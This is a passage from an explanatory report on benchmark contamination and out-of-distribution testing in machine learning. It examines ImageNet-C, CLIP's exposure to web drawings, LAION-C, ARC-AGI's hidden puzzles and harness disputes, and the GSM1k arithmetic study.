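| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 13%. AugMix combines many kinds of alteration, so some of them are more likely to resemble a new corruption. (The last row is less comparable with the others, because that network came ready-trained with different settings.)

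The new test does not seem to be harder in general. Five other robust models, which did not rely mainly on augmentation, did not do consistently worse on it. Their errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points from the old test to the new one.

The new scores also depend on which ten corruptions were selected. If two of them had been left out, AutoAugment would have had an error of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard augmentation. AugMix would still have had a clearly lower error, at 54.3%.

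Resemblance does not explain every case. Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training images in the style of artworks, lost much of its gain although its images don't look like any of the corruptions. The distance measure is also imperfect. It gave one of the new noises a large distance from ImageNet-C, even though that noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and all the augmentation methods did much better on it than standard training did.

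Even so, this is a clear case of overfitting to the shift. New corruptions exposed Patch Gaussian's weakness, which new photographs with the original 15 corruptions would not have done. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the corruptions as a dataset. ImageNet-C then has only 15 test items, and researchers need a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. They say the four extra corruptions that came with ImageNet-C can't serve this purpose because they are too similar to the original 15.

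### Drawings on the web

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. It classifies a picture by finding the description that matches it best, so it needs no training on ImageNet. CLIP did far better than networks trained on ImageNet at recognising objects in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures. Both tests are out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, and many researchers took CLIP's scores as evidence that it generalises unusually well. But the web is full of drawings and paintings, so CLIP had probably trained on many of them.

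OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, so Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used LAION-400M, a public dataset of about the same size. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had near-duplicates in its training data, but 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

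That comparison can't show how much the similar pictures helped, because commonly drawn objects may also be easier to recognise. The researchers therefore trained the model again without the similar pictures. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that, so the remaining pictures were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's were.

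For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, which reduced CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, would score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's lead over such a network fell from about 36 points to 31, so it kept roughly 85% of its lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similar pictures contributed to CLIP's accuracy but were not the main factor, and that CLIP had learned more general features from its large and varied training data.

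The procedure still left many drawings in the training data. For example, it might delete sketches of dogs that closely matched a test sketch but keep sketches of other animals. The researchers acknowledged this and said they had not measured CLIP's true OOD performance. Measuring it would require deciding what counts as a sketch, and they were unsure whether tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs should count.

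A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, classed a picture as natural if it kept fine texture and as a *rendition* if its texture was flat or simplified. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, then trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of LAION's pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the collection from which the earlier study had removed pictures similar to any of six test sets.

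They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. They also removed misplaced images from the tests, such as ordinary photographs in a set of paintings.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

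The model trained without renditions scored less than half as well on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It scored slightly better on natural images, so its training set was not worse in general. On most rendition tests, its accuracy was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size, and this ratio changed little as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

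CLIP kept most of its lead when researchers removed close matches to the test images from its training data, but it lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they removed the renditions. This undermines the earlier conclusion that CLIP's lead came mainly from more general features. Training on photographs did help somewhat with drawings, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. The ratio was stable across the dataset sizes tested, but nobody has run the experiment on the hundreds of millions of pictures used to train the full model.

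Nobody put those drawings into LAION to raise a score on ImageNet-Sketch, and a developer who wants a model to recognise drawings should train it on drawings. But the model's ImageNet-Sketch score then measures how well it handles a familiar kind of picture, so the score can't be used to judge how well the model would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Six artificial distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the same thing has happened to ImageNet-C. Noise, blur, fog and compression are common in web pictures, so most of its corruptions are no longer OOD for a model trained on them. They designed six distortions that they considered too artificial to appear often online:

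- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image in short, slanted strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

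Each distortion has five strengths. The images come from ImageNet's validation set, sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their test is further from web data than ImageNet-C. First, when they searched LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts, they easily found similar pictures. This does not rule out that LAION also contains pictures like the new corruptions. The code for Glitched, for example, was inspired by a program already available online, so similar pictures may be online as well.

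Models scored uniformly well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied more. This difference is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose LAION-C's distortions partly for their difficulty and made the strongest level so hard that either people or a standard model could only guess. A distortion can be hard because it hides the object, even if the model has seen that distortion before.

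The third and more direct kind of evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a network finds in two collections of images and is lower when the collections are more alike. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The result depends on the network used, which here was trained in the same way as CLIP. FID measures how different the collections are overall, so LAION could still contain a few pictures with the new distortions. Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that a small proportion can be enough to affect test results.

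Li and colleagues compared 58 models with 19 human observers. The observers saw each distorted image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object, the researchers fine-tuned a large model trained on web pictures and ImageNet (a ViT-Huge) on more than 336,000 other ImageNet images with the same six distortions.

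| Distortion | Best person | Best listed model | ViT-Huge | ViT-Huge, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

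Fine-tuning raised accuracy on every distortion, so the distorted images contain enough information for models to classify them more accurately. The gains also show that anyone can train for this test as easily as for ImageNet-C. The size of the gain on Stickers is uncertain because the paper's table disagrees with its separate figures for the five strengths, which average 45.4% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after. The corresponding figures for Mosaic roughly agree with the table. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on spurious features, and they do not recommend fine-tuning to make models more robust. Like Hendrycks and Dietterich, they ask researchers not to train on the test's distortions, except for analysis.

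The models that had not been fine-tuned also did well. The best overall scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for people. Each person saw only two distortions, so the human figure averages the best scores on all six. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had been much better than models at recognising distorted images. Li and colleagues think the models had probably never encountered these distortions in training, and find it reassuring that they can now handle unexpected input so well.

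If the distortions really were new to the models, training on them can't explain the improvement, and this is a good reason not to dismiss all the robustness of web-trained models as familiarity with the test. The studies of CLIP are consistent with this conclusion, since a model can depend on drawings in its training data to recognise drawings and still cope better than older networks with a new distortion.

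But the models may have done well for the wrong reason. At full strength, Stickers and Geometric Shapes cover more than 90% of the object on average, and some models still identify it. Li and colleagues think these models probably use whatever background remains visible. That would be the same shortcut as recognising a cow by its grass, because the distortions leave objects against their usual backgrounds. The models outperform people most on these two distortions and on Luminance Checkerboard, while people do slightly better on Mosaic, which replaces the whole picture. Models and people also tended to make different mistakes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images, their agreement was at most about 0.45.

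### When the training data are secret

Researchers still use ImageNet-C and similar tests to evaluate models trained on very large datasets. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses ImageNet-C as one of its tests of robustness to distribution shift. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts ImageNet-C's approach to models that handle both images and text.

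In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models with 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, the nine models in the main comparison lost at most one point of accuracy on roughly 65% to 90% of the mild alterations. Even strong noise and compression often had little effect. But enlarging a low-resolution image or stretching parts of it could lower accuracy by up to 34 points. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a severe change in brightness.

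This could be because noisy and compressed pictures are common on the web and stretched ones are not. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models' design is responsible, since these models process an image as a grid of patches. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often each kind of picture appeared in training. The models' weights are public, but they don't show which pictures the developers used. Glass blur and elastic stretching are both among ImageNet-C's original 15 corruptions, so part of that test may still be OOD for these models, or it may just be hard.

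Scores alone don't show whether a test is OOD, because a high score may reflect either familiarity or good generalisation. Checking requires access to both the test and the training data. With LAION, researchers could search for duplicates, estimate the share of drawings, delete them and train again. Outsiders can do none of this for GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two models scored 54.1% and 50.2% when Li and colleagues tested them on LAION-C, but the distance of 70 was measured from LAION, so it doesn't show how far the test is from those models' training data.

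*OODBench* checks for overlap between test and training data only in models whose developers list their training data in full or make the training reproducible. It leaves out models trained on in-house data and those with incomplete lists, because nobody can verify their training data line by line. Its overlap rates therefore apply only to unusually open models, not to most of the best-known commercial systems.

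Publishing the training data helps, but checking it still isn't easy. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M for their first study, broken links and missing files left them with 377 million pictures. Their second study needed thousands of hand-labelled images to separate drawings from photographs, one of the clearer distinctions between kinds of picture. A complete list of pictures also wouldn't show how the developer altered them during training, so an outsider would need the augmentation code as well to find out whether a model had been trained on something like ImageNet-C's noise.

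## Private test sets and training on similar tasks: the case of ARC-AGI

A benchmark's owner can keep test items secret so that developers cannot memorise them. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules, has had hidden puzzles since the AI researcher François Chollet created it in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now maintains it and runs an annual competition. The foundation believes that some models have trained on so many similar puzzles that secrecy no longer protects the test, though it does not claim that anyone has leaked the hidden ones.

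### A new rule in every puzzle

An ARC puzzle consists of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells on a side. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and must apply the same rule to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and a partly correct grid earns nothing. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle in which shapes like spaceships have coloured particles inside them, and the rule moves the particles to the space in front of the nose.

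*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that people wrote all the puzzles and that each follows a different logic. Solving them requires no language or facts about the world, only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count.

Each ARC puzzle has a different rule, so a rule memorised from one doesn't help with the next. ARC doesn't target a suspected shortcut, as HANS does, so when a model fails, the score shows that the model didn't find the rule, but not what it did instead.

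Keeping the test puzzles hidden rules out memorised answers, and their simple content removes most of the advantage of broad knowledge. Each hidden puzzle has a new rule, but it shares its format, ten colours and underlying concepts, such as symmetry and containment, with the public puzzles. For a model that has trained on enough puzzles of this kind, the hidden set is therefore close to a random-split test in which each item is a whole puzzle.

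### Semi-private and private

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Land lists four sets of puzzles:

| Set | Puzzles | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Learning the format and the basic ideas |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | The foundation's leaderboards |
| Private | 120 | Final ranking in the competition |

(Chollet and colleagues give 400 for the public training set, all of them from ARC-AGI-1.)

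The semi-private set exists because companies run their best models on their own servers. To test one, the foundation has to send it the puzzles through the company's API, so the company could in principle keep a copy. Chollet and colleagues accept that this carries some risk of leakage.

The private set avoids the risk because competitors hand over their programs, which run offline. Using it only for the final ranking also limits what competitors can learn from repeated scoring. But a company that won't hand over its model can't take part. The foundation therefore tests the best-known commercial models, whose training data are secret, on the less secure set.

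### From 20% to 91%

The best scores have risen a long way, though not all on the same set:

| Date | Set | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% | Search through combinations of hand-written operations |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | Extra training on each test puzzle's examples |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | The same, after training on generated puzzles |
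| By February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 84.6% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, a commercial model |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | Fields Model, a competition entry |

The first three scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and from Chollet and colleagues. The fourth comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), which also lists a score of 55.5% for 2024, from a team called MindsAI. The latest score comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition results of 4 December. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same score, and both report that four teams passed 85%.

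Commercial models and competition entries work under very different limits. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24% at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle. The gap in scores therefore reflects money and computing power as well as the choice of puzzles.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Companies soon had a reason to care about the score, because in 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC results in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test scores.

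### Training for a secret test

The foundation describes a way to prepare for the hidden puzzles without seeing any of them:

1. Ask a model to write new puzzles in the public format.
2. Have it solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. Keep the solutions that a program can confirm are right.
4. Train the model on the reasoning behind those solutions, and start again.

Nobody has to write or mark anything by hand, so a developer could produce millions of puzzles this way.

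A toy calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that every rule consists of two steps, each drawn from a list of 50 operations such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area". There are then 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible rules. If a developer generates n puzzles at random, the share of the rules they can expect to cover is

1 − (1 − 1/2,500)ⁿ.

Suppose that every puzzle, including those in the private set, uses a rule made of two steps in order, each chosen at random from 50 operations. There are 2,500 such rules, and 1,000 training puzzles would cover about 33% of them, while 10,000 would cover about 98%. With three steps there are 125,000 rules, so 10,000 puzzles would cover only about 8%, but a million would cover nearly all. The grids in the private set would still be new to a model trained on those million puzzles, but it would already have practised nearly all the rules. Real ARC puzzles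 don't come from a fixed list of rules, and their designers try to make each one unlike the others, so nobody can calculate coverage for them this way.

Training on puzzles similar to ARC-AGI's would be overfitting to the shift, as with VQA-CP, so new private puzzles of the same kind would not reveal it. The test is meant to measure how well a system learns something new, but the score no longer measures that once enough practice has made this kind of puzzle familiar.

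Competitors have openly used part of this method, which the rules allow. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, relied heavily on generated puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the winning teams needed hundreds of thousands of them to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Generated puzzles are therefore a practical way to prepare, but they didn't bring a small model on a small budget close to solving the benchmark.

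### Green is 3

The foundation's direct evidence that this has happened to commercial models is a fragment of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store each colour as a number, and the foundation gave the model only the numbers, in a prompt that did not mention ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code.

This is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Someone who knew ARC's ten colours but not their numbers would match both of these correctly one time in 90, and there was no apparent reason for colours to come up at all. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC must be well represented in the model's training data, which seems right.

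This doesn't mean the model's score is inflated. The public puzzles are meant for training, and web training data would also include papers, programs and discussions that use the colour code. The fragment doesn't show that Google generated puzzles for training, let alone that the model had seen any hidden ones. It also comes from only one model, while the foundation's claim is about frontier reasoning models in general.

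Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting is accidental or intentional, and can't measure how much it helps. They also regard much of the progress as genuine, since the new models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. They claim that this same ability lets a model benefit from similar puzzles without having memorised any of the test.

Comparing public and semi-private scores doesn't settle the size of the effect either. Land built a solver from several commercial models, and it scored 76.1% on the public evaluation set and 72.9% on the semi-private one. With 120 puzzles in each set, the difference is about four puzzles and could easily be chance. The small gap is weak evidence against overfitting to the public puzzles, but the comparison can't detect practice on similar puzzles, which would raise both scores.

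Models also do worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1. Practice on similar puzzles could have raised the ARC-AGI-1 scores and so explain part of the drop, but the designers also made the new puzzles harder on purpose. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the old ones. Vahdati and colleagues say they cannot determine whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because of contamination and tuning for the benchmark.

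CompressARC is a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's. Its designers may have used what they knew about ARC when they chose its structure, but the result shows that some of ARC-AGI-1 can be solved without training on similar tasks. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 20% and 93% could be closed without such training.

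To find out, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the suspect material, as they did with CLIP and drawings. Only the companies can do that for their own models.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by changing both the task and the relationship between the public and hidden sets. In ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026, the system plays simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. It can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but it gets no instructions and has to find out by trial and error what the keys do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the system learned in the earlier ones.

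The score depends on how many actions the system takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system needs a, the level scores

(h/a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating people. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%, though the foundation stops a run at five times the human figure to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first scores at most 1/15, or 6.7%. Very low scores on this test therefore don't mean that a system can do almost nothing.

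Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for a level is roughly the median result among those who finished it, so a score of 100% means doing about as well as a typical beginner who finished the level.

Its designers wanted each game to be new, and they tested this by program length. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

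This check helps to remove near-copies, but two games that pass may still have a lot in common. Suppose each game's solution is a program of 100 lines, and the two programs share 50 lines. A combined program needs 150 lines, which is only 25% shorter than 200, so the games pass. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, a combined one can't be shorter than the longer of them, so the check only catches games that have practically the same solution.

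The more important change was how the foundation divided the games. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for each private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The public games are easier and serve only as a demonstration. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games, so they are out of distribution for a model trained on the public set. Developers who study the public games know that the hidden ones differ but not how, whereas researchers who competed on VQA-CP knew how its test set differed from its training set.

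An early experiment suggests that a system can improve on games similar to those it was designed for without improving on unfamiliar ones. Researchers at Duke University designed a *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use, around a few public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, which the researchers had not had access to, it scored 0% both ways. The ARC Prize Foundation also published a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves, to show that high scores on the public set are not evidence of ability.

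Developers could still generate millions of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on those. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants its official leaderboard to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. It can choose the harness for an official test, but it can't inspect a company's training data. It also has to send the semi-private games through the companies' APIs, as it did with the puzzles.

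### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

No model scored above 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. The foundation's April 2026 report gives Claude Opus 4.6 the highest score, 0.50%. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

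The disagreement over harnesses had started in July with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such models write hidden reasoning before each reply. The foundation's Standard harness gives the model its earlier reply on the next turn, but not the hidden reasoning. The model then has to work out again anything about the game that it didn't write in its reply.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this understated what the model could do. OpenAI ran it with one setting that kept its reasoning from turn to turn and another, called compaction, that summarised old material when the conversation grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts its overall score at 38.3% with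 the two settings and 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold difference, but OpenAI reported a threefold one, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

Chollet replied that a harness is off limits if it was made for the benchmark or has knowledge of the benchmark's format built in, but that general settings available to every user of the API are acceptable. He recognised that companies might then use different settings, making their models harder to compare, but thought this tolerable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

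For Astra, the foundation ran both versions itself. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
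| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helped a great deal in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". A plausible explanation is that a model that doesn't retain its reasoning has to reconstruct the game on every turn, so it benefits from more effort than a model that does retain it. The adapter runs in the table cost about $17,000 to $19,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $48,000 for the Standard runs.

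Most of the confusion came from comparing scores across harnesses. Constantin describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

On this evidence, the higher score should not be called gaming. Remembering one's own reasoning is a general ability that human players also have, and the foundation's description of the adapter does not suggest that it contains hints about the games. By contrast, the designers of Duke's harness built it around particular games, and its benefit did not carry over to an unfamiliar one. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapter score is closer to what someone using Astra with these settings would get.

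Neither score shows whether Astra had practised on similar games, which would have inflated both. The foundation observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A model that is very good at learning new games might do this, but so might one trained on many generated games. Constantin notes that the foundation does not claim Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI).

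The difference between harnesses has persisted in newer models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness by December, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%. The foundation plans an early 2027 release of ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

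The competition offers a better chance of finding out how a system was prepared. Tufa Labs, a research group, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%, and the Fields Model team came second, 1.40 points behind. All the winning solutions are open source, so researchers can look for game-specific strategies in the code and run the programs on new games. If an entry builds on an existing language model, though, they would also need to know what that model was trained on.

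## Whether any fixed test can stay uncontaminated

VQA-CP, ImageNet-C and the first two versions of ARC-AGI all became less informative as researchers and companies worked on them. The three cases suggest a general argument that every fixed OOD test will go the same way:

1. A test that guides research gives away information about itself, including scores, the format of its items, examples and often the rule by which its designers built it.
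2. Developers use this information, or it reaches their models through the data they gather.
3. The information can raise a model's score without giving the model the ability that the test should measure.

If all three are true, systems built after a test comes into use are increasingly prepared for it, and the test stops being out-of-distribution for them. *Contamination*, in this broad sense, means that some information about a test has reached the training or selection of the system it scores, even if no answers have leaked.

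Each premise is open to a serious objection. If a test is used only once and nobody sees it beforehand, developers have no information about it to exploit. An organiser might also publish so little about a test that developers can learn almost nothing from it. And a test might include so many kinds of change that nobody could prepare for them all without acquiring the ability being tested.

### A sealed test

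If an institute wrote an OOD test in secret, ran it offline on one finished model, published the score and destroyed the items, the model's developers could not have prepared for it. The argument's first premise would then be false. A fixed test can therefore stay uncontaminated, but this one could not be used to evaluate another model or to check the published score.

Outsiders could not check the answers to a private test, and mistakes are common even in careful work. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 2,108 arithmetic problems and had others solve them without seeing the intended answers. The solvers' answers matched the intended ones on only 1,419 problems. An institute could run the same check in private, but outsiders would have to trust that it had.

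Nobody could repeat the measurement either. The institute could score ten models on the same day and rank them, but next year's models would need a new test. Developers would also learn little from a score of 60%, since they couldn't tell whether the model had relied on backgrounds, misread the questions or been marked down because of wrong labels. HANS was useful largely because McCoy and colleagues could show which sentences BERT got wrong.

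Keeping a test set secret doesn't guarantee that it is out-of-distribution. A secret set of pencil sketches wouldn't be out-of-distribution for a model trained on pictures from the web, because those pictures include sketches.

### How much a score gives away

A score on 1,000 yes/no items can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information, while the answers amount to 1,000 bits. Publishing only a few rounded scores, as the Ladder does, therefore protects the items fairly well.

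Rounding the reported scores does little to hide how the test distribution differs from the training distribution, because even a small amount of information about the difference can be valuable. On VQA-CP, a competitor mainly needs to know whether the answer frequencies are reversed between training and test, which is a single bit of information. Two submissions would reveal it, because guessing with the inverted frequencies scored more than 57 points higher on yes/no questions than guessing with the training frequencies. Rounding scores coarsely enough to hide that gap would also hide nearly every real improvement.

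Developers can choose not to exploit what they know about a benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues note that many already delete training text that overlaps heavily with one. This removes copies of the test items but leaves material that resembles them.

### Too many changes to prepare for

A test could ask for the product of two random 20-digit numbers. Its rule would be public and never change, and developers could train on as many examples as they like. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ possible pairs, too many to memorise, so a system that keeps getting new ones right can multiply 20-digit numbers.

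The test is not out-of-distribution for a system trained this way, but the score still measures what it should. A familiar test becomes uninformative only if developers can prepare a system for it without the system acquiring the ability being tested.

Developers can usually train for a test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure when the test is narrower than that ability. HANS covers three rules, and ImageNet-C covers 15 corruptions. Generating a large number of variants is not enough to prevent this, since a developer who generates millions of similar puzzles may cover most of what a hidden set contains. The generator also has to cover the whole ability. This is possible for multiplication, but not for most of the abilities that OOD tests are meant to measure. Nobody knows how to write a generator that covers all of language understanding, or every way in which photographs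 can differ.

### What stays fixed

A test has three parts that can stay the same or change:

- The *items* are the individual questions or images with their answers. If they stay the same, a model can memorise them.
- The *generator* is the procedure that produces the items, whether a program or a group of people with instructions. If it stays the same, developers can make practice material that closely resembles the test.
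- The *kind of change* is the way the items differ from ordinary training data, such as swapped backgrounds. If it stays the same, developers can build a response to it into the model, and the response will work on new items too.

The usual remedies differ in how much they renew:

| Remedy | Items | Generator | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items in the old style | New | Same, as nearly as possible | Same |
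| Templates with new names and numbers | New | Same | Same |
| Newly dated items | New | Mostly the same | Mostly the same |
| Rounds of items written to fool a model | New | Partly new | Partly new |
| Changes kept secret until scoring | New | New | New |

### New problems in the old style

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95% on it. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, wanted to know how much of this success came from having seen the problems, so they commissioned a matching set of 1,205 new ones, GSM1k.

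The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps, without using language models. Because large numbers are harder for models, the researchers then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

Three checks suggested that GSM1k and GSM8K were about equally hard. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models trained on data older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

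Some newer models did worse on GSM1k, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families showed this pattern at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no sign of it. Even the affected models could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it solved more than half of them.

Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems even if it has also seen the old ones. They think this is more likely than the company having cleaned the training data of its largest model only.

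To look for memorisation, they measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test problems. For a problem with c characters, the measure is

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the xᵢ are the pieces of text that the model processes one after another. Models that found the problems more probable tended to do worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the relationship was modest. (The paper gives 0.36 as the rank correlation in one place and as its square in another.) The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and did not overfit. A model called Math-Shepherd was among the most overfitted, although it found the problems relatively improbable.

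Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose between saved versions of a model by benchmark score. But practice on similar problems should raise scores on GSM1k too, because the researchers made it as similar to GSM8K as they could. The gap between a model's scores on the two tests therefore mainly measures overfitting to the GSM8K items. A model that has practised on millions of generated problems could still show a gap near zero, though for school arithmetic such practice may be a way to learn the subject.

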